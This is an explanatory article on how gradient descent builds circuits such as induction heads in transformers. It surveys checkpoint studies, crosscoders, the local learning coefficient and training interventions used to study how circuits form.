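# How Gradient Descent Builds Circuits in Transformers, and Why the Training History Matters for Interpretability

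## What is a circuit, and what changes when we study how it was learned?

A circuit is a set of components in a neural network, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers use the term in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Most of that research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a transformer's architecture, data and training objective, but they don't write its circuits by hand. The circuits form during training, as a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, which often number in the billions.

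Researchers mostly look for circuits after training is over. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a typical circuit study covers a single model and often a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Such a study can establish what the network computes, but not why training produced that computation. The induction circuit, a small mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, illustrates the difference well because researchers have analyzed both its finished form and how it develops during training.

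### How a transformer moves information

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.03 for a probability of 0.97. The goal of training is to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

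At each position in the sequence the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers representing the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. At each position, the stream is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore write to separate parts of the vector,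 called subspaces, without disturbing each other. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities.

An attention head has two jobs, and a separate product of weight matrices does each. The query-key part determines where the head looks. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, it computes a score from the two residual-stream vectors x:

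score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The current position supplies the query and position j supplies the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which are positive and add up to one. The value-output part determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ

(Standard implementations also divide the scores by a constant.) Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose we run an attention-only model once, record where every head attends, and then run it again with those attention weights frozen. The logits are now a linear function of the input tokens, so we can study what each head copies without reconsidering why it attended where it did.

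*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the model's whole computation as a graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and its edges are flows of information. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular behaviour.

### The induction circuit on A B C A B ?

Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and must predict the next token. B has occurred once before, followed by C, so C is a sensible guess. Getting from the second B to the C is difficult because, at the start, the vector at C's position contains information only about C and its place in the sequence. It contains nothing about the token before C, so a query built from B has nothing there to match.

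A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token into the current position's residual stream.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query "B"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no preceding token | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

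An induction head in a later layer completes the prediction at position 5. Its query encodes the current token, B. Its keys come from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so it compares B with the third column of the table, and only position 3 matches. If that match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, softmax gives position 3 about 97 per cent of the attention. The value-output part copies the token there, C, and raises C's logit. The vector at position 3 therefore holds both "preceded by B", which the induction head uses to find the position, and "C", which it uses to make the prediction.

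This procedure does not depend on what A, B and C are. Elhage and colleagues checked this by giving a two-layer model a prompt in which the same sequence of random tokens appeared three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which words usually go together could not have helped. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to predict better without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) later used the random-token test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They chose a behavioural definition because reading the mechanism off the weights becomes much harder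 in large models with MLPs.

A single layer of attention cannot run this algorithm. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so no head can use another's output. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current word is *in*, make *mind* more likely". As a side effect, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

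Circuits in trained networks are messier than the table shows. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, on a small classification task. Each input contained two handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a third character from the same class as one of them. The network had to predict the third character's label, and it reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. It had three previous-token heads and several induction heads, with many-to-many connections between them. Singh and colleagues also describe the algorithm in more detail than "two heads", as five steps: attend to the previous token; copy it; read queries, keys and values from the right subspaces; match the query to the key; and copy the value to the output. The reading step is easy to overlook, but an induction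 head can't work if its keys come from a subspace that the previous-token head never writes to.

### Ablation and activation patching

To test whether a particular head belongs to a circuit, researchers change the network's internal activity and measure the effect on the output. Attention patterns can suggest candidates, but they aren't enough because a head may attend to the right place and still have no effect on the output.

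Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average, then measures how much the behaviour degrades. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it alone reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is given activations from an altered input. In practice, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. According to the survey, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour.

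Redundancy makes ablation results easy to misread. When Singh and colleagues removed one second-layer head at a time, losing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and losing any other hardly changed it. When they instead switched off every second-layer head but one, the strongest head scored about 98 per cent, and several others also did well. The heads' contributions add up, and the rest can cover for a missing one, so a small effect from removing a single head is poor evidence that the head does nothing.

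Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run. Suppose the clean prompt is A B C A B and the corrupted prompt is A D C A B. The corrupted prompt has no earlier B, so the induction circuit has no basis for predicting C. We then run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the previous-token head's output at position 3 with its value from the clean run. That position again carries "preceded by B", and the prediction of C should return if the account above is right. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, and it shows what restores a behaviour. The opposite, noising, puts corrupted values into a clean run and shows what breaks the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results are sensitive to details such as the choice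 of corruption, and recommends corrupted prompts that resemble the model's normal inputs.

### How gradient descent reaches a component

All of this takes the weights as given. They come from many repetitions of one update rule:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased a little. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data.

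Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches a weight in the previous-token head through the induction head is the product of three factors: the weight's effect on the previous-token head's output, that output's effect on the model's prediction through the induction head, and the prediction's effect on the loss. If the induction head does not yet pass the information on, the second factor is zero, so this gradient is zero even if the previous-token head would be valuable in a completed circuit.

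Singh and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy model of three vectors that must multiply together to give a target. With single numbers in place of vectors, the loss is

L = ½ (1 − abc)²

and gradient descent pushes *a* upward with a force of (1 − abc)bc. When all three numbers equal 0.1, that force is about 0.01. When *b* and *c* have already reached 1 and *a* is still 0.1, it is 0.9, ninety times as strong. If either *b* or *c* is exactly zero, *a* receives no push at all.

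Two things weaken this effect in real networks. The first-layer head's output also reaches the end of the network directly through the residual stream, so the head can receive a gradient for some other use. Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads did lower the loss directly early in training, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but had stopped doing so by the end. Also, even an untrained attention head passes on some information. When all scores are equal, the head at position 5 gives each of the five positions a weight of one fifth and returns their average, which contains a faint trace of C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) identifies this kind of average as the weak signal from which learning can start.

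### Static and dynamical analysis

Static analysis studies a circuit in one fixed set of weights, usually those at the end of training. For the induction circuit, the main questions are which heads matter and what they compute. Ablation, patching and reading the weight matrices can answer both. The finished model is also enough to find out whether removing a head would break the behaviour now.

Dynamical analysis studies how the circuit's parts change during training, including which part came first, what it depended on, and whether another run would have built it. We can seldom determine these things from the final weights. Barez and colleagues note, for instance, that ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear. Olsson and colleagues likewise had to examine earlier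 checkpoints to discover that induction heads form within a short window of training.

Singh and colleagues trained the same network from different seeds, which here set the initial weights, and every run built induction circuits. They then trained only the second layer of a new network, using a frozen first layer from a finished run. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer came from a run with the same seed as the new network than when it came from a run with either of two other seeds. The runs had learned the same algorithm, but the subspaces through which the heads passed information depended on the initial weights. A static description of the algorithm may therefore apply to other runs even where a description of particular directions in the residual stream would not.

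Researchers can study training by observing it, intervening in it or deriving its course mathematically. To observe a run, they measure the model at saved checkpoints. This takes comparatively little compute and works on any model with published checkpoints. But Singh and colleagues argue that the evidence it gives about learning is correlational, even when every measurement involves an ablation. One part of the model may develop just before another without helping it develop.

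An intervention changes the training run itself. In the method Singh and colleagues call clamping, the experimenter holds part of the computation at a chosen value from the first training step and watches how the rest learns. The experimenter can also fork a run by starting several continuations from one checkpoint and varying a single factor, such as the order of the data. If the continuations differ by more than repeated runs do, the differences show what that factor did. An intervention can also distort the learning it is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one of their clamps made the task somewhat easier because it separated two pieces of information that the network normally has to disentangle.

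Derivation uses the update rule to prove how training must change the weights. Muşat and colleagues took a simplified two-layer transformer with 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the input vectors, and proved that training can move those weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of D. Their experiments showed that three of the 19 are enough for an induction head, which reduces the formation of the circuit to three equations. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Their model also stores each layer's output alongside the residual stream instead of adding the two together as an ordinary transformer does, so training doesn't have to find the right subspace.

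## How can a circuit be measured while it is still forming?

Muşat and colleagues derived equations for their simplified transformer, but nobody has such equations for a full-sized language model, so researchers have to measure the circuit checkpoint by checkpoint. Most of their tools test for a property of the finished circuit, such as a head attending to the previous token. A half-built circuit may not have that property yet, or it may work in some other way.

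### Models with published checkpoints

Most developers release only a model's final weights. The best-known exception is Pythia, a family of language models that the research organisation EleutherAI built for studying training. It has 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 (the random initial weights) to step 143,000 (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*). Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. Twenty checkpoints come before step 10,000. After that, they are 1,000 steps apart, so an event that takes less than 2 billion tokens can fall between two of them.

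A single run can't show whether an event is typical or specific to its seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) therefore adds 45 runs to the Pythia family, which gives ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with different data orders. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained on far more text. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 1B, ranging from 2 billion to 3,048 billion tokens into training. For OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, Xu's earliest checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens, too late to show how any earlier circuits formed.

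### Attention scores and ablation at each checkpoint

The simplest approach is to score the attention patterns and then ablate the heads at every checkpoint, as researchers do with a finished model. Xu did this for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and found that the two measurements can disagree in either direction.

Xu's selectivity score compares the attention a head pays to a target position with the attention it pays to other positions. For a previous-token head, the target is the preceding token. Xu sorted heads into classes by their selectivity in the finished model, with a threshold of 30, and followed each class back through earlier checkpoints. To test whether the model relied on a class, Xu set the outputs of all the heads in that class to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same number of heads. Xu calls this a closure test.

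One of the classes consists of heads that attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. The usual explanation is that the head then attends to the first token, because every later position can attend to it, and if the head copies almost nothing from there, its output stays close to zero.

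The table gives some of Xu's results. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the ablation's effect was from the average effect of the five random ablations. Negative numbers for accuracy and positive numbers for loss mean that ablating these heads hurt performance more than ablating random ones.

| Model | Tokens seen | Head class in the finished model | Selectivity | Accuracy | Loss |
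|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.5 billion | first-token | 1.0 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | previous-token | 74 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 2 billion | first-token | 3.1 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | first-token | 0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMoE | 419 billion | first-token | 29.6 | −6.1 | −0.1 |
| OLMoE | 838 billion | first-token | 187 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

After 2 billion tokens (step 1,000), the heads of OLMo 1B that later became first-token heads paid less attention to the first token than to a typical position, yet removing them clearly lowered accuracy. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, the previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern after 1 billion tokens (step 512), but removing them did not change accuracy and even improved the loss. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the first-token heads rose sixfold between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from removing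 them hardly changed. Judging by selectivity alone, an important circuit would seem to have formed in that interval, although the model had relied on these heads all along.

Xu concludes that function can come before the attention pattern. The OLMo test measures next-token prediction, so it shows only that the heads were useful for something at step 1,000, and they may have been doing a different job from their final one. The loss after removing them also hardly differed from the loss after removing random heads, and five random sets give only a rough estimate of the normal spread. Xu acknowledges that a small spread can inflate the scores. In the finished OLMo 1B, one group of heads scored 36 standard deviations on loss and another scored 1.8, although removing the second group raised the loss by more.

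The choice of damage measure also matters. When Xu removed a group of nine heads from the finished Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 28 to 21 per cent and the average logit of the correct token fell by 3, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes this gap to later layers partly making up for the missing heads, but much of it may have a simpler explanation. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if all the logits fall by the same amount, the probabilities and the loss don't change. A drop in one logit is therefore weak evidence of damage unless we know what happened to the others.

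These groups came from a clustering method that looked for heads whose attention becomes focused on the same inputs. In the two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, all four groups that Xu tested passed the ablation test, one of them only weakly. In OLMoE, the method found a group of 22 heads with a statistical signal well above chance, but removing them improved the model's predictions. Heads that are active together may share an input without computing anything useful together, so Xu treats such a group as a hypothesis until ablation confirms it.

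### Matching features across checkpoints

A head keeps the same position in the network throughout training, so the fifth head of the third layer is the same block of weights at every checkpoint, however much the values of those weights change. A feature, by contrast, is a direction in a model's activations that stands for some property of the text, such as the current word being a plural noun. Barez and colleagues point out that different checkpoints may represent the same information in different bases, so a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another.

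Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and at first marks plural nouns by adding the vector (1, 0). Later in training it marks them with (0, 1), and the layers that use this information have adjusted to the change. The model still represents plurality as well as before, but a detector built for the first direction now reads zero. A researcher who relied on that detector would conclude that the feature had disappeared.

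The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Training one autoencoder per checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because entry 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with entry 500 in the next. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. It reads the activations aₜ(x) that every checkpoint t produces for the same token x, and combines them into a single list of feature strengths:

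f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + b)

It then has to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations from that shared list, with a separate set of directions Dₜ for each checkpoint:

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + cₜ

Here E, D, b and c are learned weights, and σ sets most of the feature strengths to zero. Entry 500 now refers to the same feature at every checkpoint, even if the feature's direction changes. The training loss also includes a penalty for every active feature, in proportion to the length of the feature's direction at each checkpoint. Training therefore shrinks that length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations, and the remaining length shows how strongly each checkpoint represents the feature.

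Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from one middle layer of each model. They used all 20 checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training. Some features existed in the random initial weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Feature directions also changed sharply at that point, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and rotated slowly from then on. Most features that had formed lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

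The loss had already fallen a long way before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute this early progress to simple statistics about how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. The model's predictions closely matched these frequencies by the time most features started to form.

In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated pattern, as an induction head does, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order in which information moves through the induction circuit, but the features come from one middle layer and may not form at the same steps as the attention heads. Ge and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (0.31).

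They then linked the features to the model's behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to produce a plural verb although the nearest noun, "desk", is singular. Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" formed later. On this task and two others, removing tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's performance, and keeping only tens of features was enough to recover it.

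The method assumes that what a feature responds to stays fixed throughout training, because the list f(x) doesn't depend on the checkpoint. A feature can only grow, fade or turn. If a model starts with a feature for all capitalised words and gradually narrows it to names, the crosscoder can only represent this as one feature fading while another grows, so what looks like replacement may be gradual refinement. The computation required also grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which is why Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154.

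### The local learning coefficient

Researchers who use crosscoders still have to work out which changes matter. The local learning coefficient is a single number that describes the shape of the loss around the current weights, and computing it requires no prior idea of the mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function.

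Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum of the loss, w*, and ask how much of the surrounding weight space is almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case it follows a power law:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The general law has an extra logarithmic factor.) Once the error is small, λ is also the number of additional bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the error.

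We can calculate λ by hand for a model with a single weight w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the loss with the lower coefficient stays below ε over a wider range of weights.

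A loss of 100w² is much steeper than w², but its coefficient is still 1/2, because steepness changes the constant in front of the power, not the exponent. The coefficient is therefore closer to a count of the directions in which the loss changes than to the width of a valley. Each ordinary quadratic direction adds 1/2, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change at all adds nothing. The toy loss ½(1 − abc)² from the previous section has three weights, but near a = b = c = 1 we can move along the surface abc = 1 without changing the loss. That leaves only one direction in which the loss changes, so the coefficient is 1/2 instead of 3/2.

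Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by disturbing the weights and measuring how much worse the loss becomes:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the disturbed weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data points and β is a constant, normally 1/log n. The disturbed weights come from a random walk that takes noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards w*. Ignoring the pull, the walk visits a point w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). For L = w², this distribution is a bell curve with an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the formula returns 1/2. For L = w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), and the formula returns 1/4.

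Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived the true values, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. The true values for transformers are unknown, so comparisons between similar models, or between checkpoints of one model, are more trustworthy than any single value.

### Stages in the training of two small transformers

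*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two small models. One was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. It read pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, then had to predict the output for a new input. Hoogland and colleagues placed boundaries wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, and only then examined what had changed between them.

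| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads start to form; the coefficient falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | after 17,000 | no significant change found |
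| Regression | 0–1,000 | learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | gets worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones; many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | no significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues compared the weight matrices of attention heads in the language model and found that, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to a shared subspace of the residual stream. Neither the attention patterns nor the model's outputs yet showed a measurable sign of the circuit, so a researcher who tracked only those would have dated its beginnings too late.

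Why should the boundaries mean anything? The argument comes from Bayesian statistics, where learning spreads probability over all possible weights and the data gradually concentrate it. Which region of weight space wins depends approximately on the quantity

F = nL + λ log n

where lower is better. Suppose that one region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. With little data the simpler region wins. As n grows, the difference in loss counts for more, and at about 43,000 examples the advantage passes to the more complex region. A Bayesian learner would switch quite suddenly, and its coefficient would jump.

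But gradient descent follows one path through weight space and doesn't weigh whole regions, so for ordinary training this is an analogy, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. They also apply the estimator throughout training, although the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss and a network in mid-training is unlikely to be at one. In the theory's standard example the coefficient rises, but in both models it sometimes fell. The shrinking weights offer a partial explanation for the regression model, since weights that no longer affect the output stop counting toward the coefficient. The fall in the language model remains unexplained. The match between stages and internal changes is therefore an empirical finding about these runs. Similar stages appeared with other seeds, but the experiments don't show that a change in the geometry causes a circuit to form.

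### The coefficient of a single head

A local learning coefficient for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) vary the weights of one attention head while holding the rest of the network fixed. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see what the head is useful for.

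Wang and colleagues applied this measure to the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged, with similar shapes for heads that ended up with the same function. A standard clustering algorithm recovered the types of head from the curves alone. In the second layer, heads with simple general rules, such as induction heads, finished with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many specific token sequences. The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablating both showed that this head mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

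The method also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as an opening bracket followed some words later by a closing one. A one-layer model can learn simple multigrams, so they used text generated by such a model to measure how much information about multigrams each head of the two-layer model held. In the first-layer multigram heads, this information declined relative to information about ordinary text, starting at about the time previous-token heads formed. This was surprising because ablation suggested that these multigram heads worked on multigrams throughout training.

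Wang and colleagues propose that the heads changed roles. Early on, each layer memorised simple multigrams on its own. Later the first-layer heads lost some of theirs and began passing information to the second layer, which handled harder cases such as a closing quotation mark inside brackets. Three checks support this account. Ablating one first-layer head damaged bracket matching late in training, but a different set of patterns at step 8,500. The weights of the multigram heads in the two layers also became better aligned after that step. Finally, blocking only the first-layer heads' input to the second-layer bracket head raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time Wang and colleagues had predicted. By the end of training the same block had little effect on unnested brackets, which the second-layer head could handle alone.

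Wang and colleagues present this work as part of developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand a network's structure from how it forms. The multigram circuit is the programme's most persuasive result here, because the coefficient led to an unexpected finding that independent methods then confirmed. However, estimating the coefficient takes a lot of computation. Doing so at every checkpoint of Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, though a version with fewer random walks took about 2 hours on a Google TPU chip. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) attributes the long running time to the random walk, which needs many passes over the data before the estimate settles.

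Scale is another limit. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the per-head version only on toy models. They add that nearly all the evidence for the coefficient is retrospective, meaning that researchers found a transition in the curve after training and matched it to an event they could identify. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

### Intervening in the run

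To find out whether one part of a circuit helped another to form, researchers have to change the training run itself.

Forking a run can show when its outcome becomes fixed. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment from 2020 in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training from various checkpoints, each time with different random noise in the gradient steps. To compare two finished copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss along the straight line between them:

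θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B, for s from 0 to 1

If the loss rises partway between the copies, a barrier separates them. Copies that split early in training could end up with a barrier between them, while copies that split later usually had none. By then, the noise no longer affected which region the run would reach. The lack of a barrier doesn't prove that the copies contain the same circuits, because two networks with no barrier between them can still compute their answers differently.

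The experimenter can also change the data in one fork. Achille and colleagues (2019), cited by Barez and colleagues, degraded the training data for a limited period. Early degradation left permanent deficits, but the same degradation later in training did not. An experimenter could not detect such a critical period from the network's final weights.

Suppressing a component during training tests whether later learning needs it. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn to fill in missing words. In these models, some heads come to attend between grammatically related words shortly before the model improves at grammar. Suppressing this attention pattern during training delayed the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the two are linked than the order of events alone. Ablation tests something different, because it removes a component after the rest of the network has come to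 rely on it. During suppression, the network has time to build a substitute, so if the improvement had come without delay, that would not have shown the pattern was irrelevant.

The opposite intervention gives the network a component in its final form from the start, as in the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues. If the rest of the circuit then forms much sooner, the lack of that component had probably delayed it. Suppression and clamping both require training the network again. An exact fork requires not only the published weights but also the training data in their original order and the internal state of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight updates.

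### The bias of measures built from the finished circuit

Clamping requires knowing the finished circuit, as do many of the measurements. Xu chose heads by their role at the end of training and traced them back through it. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers usually derive a progress measure, a number that tracks a mechanism as it forms, from the completed mechanism. Such a measure can show when the final mechanism appeared, but if its value is low early in training, the component may have been doing nothing, or doing something else.

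Wang and colleagues found that at step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple multigrams. Scored on their final roles, these heads would have looked unfinished, although the model was already using them. The same may be true of the first-token heads in OLMo 1B, which mattered at step 1,000 but did not yet attend to the first token. Selecting heads by their final role also misses any head that performed that role early in training and later stopped.

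Researchers can reduce this bias by classifying the heads again at every checkpoint and ablating them on examples that need one particular skill. In OLMo 1B, they could take the heads that later become first-token heads, ablate them at step 1,000, and measure the effect separately on word pairs, common phrases and repeated sequences. If ablation mainly hurt performance on one of these, the heads probably had an earlier function that is not visible in their final attention pattern.

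## What happens in a language model when induction heads form?

Early in training, a language model's induction heads form over a short period. During the same period, its predictions late in a text improve sharply and its loss curve shows a bump. Olsson and colleagues discovered this in 2022 and called it a phase change, comparing it to ice melting. They also hypothesized that induction heads, including ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in large models. The phase change is well established, but later experiments have made this hypothesis less likely.

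### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had no MLPs. Six were full-scale, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models trained only on books and models with an altered architecture. They saved 200 checkpoints of each small model over about 10 billion tokens of training, but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each full-scale model.

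They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's average loss at two positions in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

By token 50 the model can already identify the language and the type of document, so the score measures how much the next 450 tokens improve its predictions. If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). This means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

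Induction heads were identified using sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which is where an induction head should attend.

In every model with more than one layer, the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Olsson and colleagues place this change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for large models, which is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training, and at 1 to 3 billion for small ones. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period. The one-layer models developed no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

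A language model's loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then flattens. During the phase change it steepened again for a while, which Olsson and colleagues saw at no other point in training. The loss is an average over many kinds of tokens, so a visible bump means many predictions changed at once.

Changes in how well the models predicted individual tokens suggest what they had learned. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from earlier in the text would explain that mistake, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

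A scheduled change in the training settings probably didn't cause the bump. The learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window for the small models, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump. The models trained only on books went through the same change as the others.

After the phase change, the score stayed near −0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The score doesn't change when the loss falls by the same amount at both positions. For example, losses of 3.0 and 2.6 give the same score as losses of 2.0 and 1.6. A constant score therefore doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stayed the same.

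### How strong is the evidence?

Olsson and colleagues offered six lines of evidence and graded how strongly each one supports two claims, that induction heads account for some of in-context learning and that they account for most of it. These are the grades for the second claim.

| Evidence | Kind | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | correlation in time | medium | medium | medium |
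| A change in architecture shifts both | intervention in training | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | intervention at saved checkpoints | strong | medium | not tested |
| Some induction heads also handle abstract patterns | examples | – | – | plausible |
| The weights explain how the heads work | analysis of the mechanism | weak | – | – |
| Large models develop much as small ones do | analogy | – | – | analogy only |

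Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in the small models by setting one head's output to zero at a time while keeping all attention patterns frozen. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP that depends on it only incidentally. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, which would have taken much more compute, so their best evidence is missing for the models that the hypothesis is mainly about.

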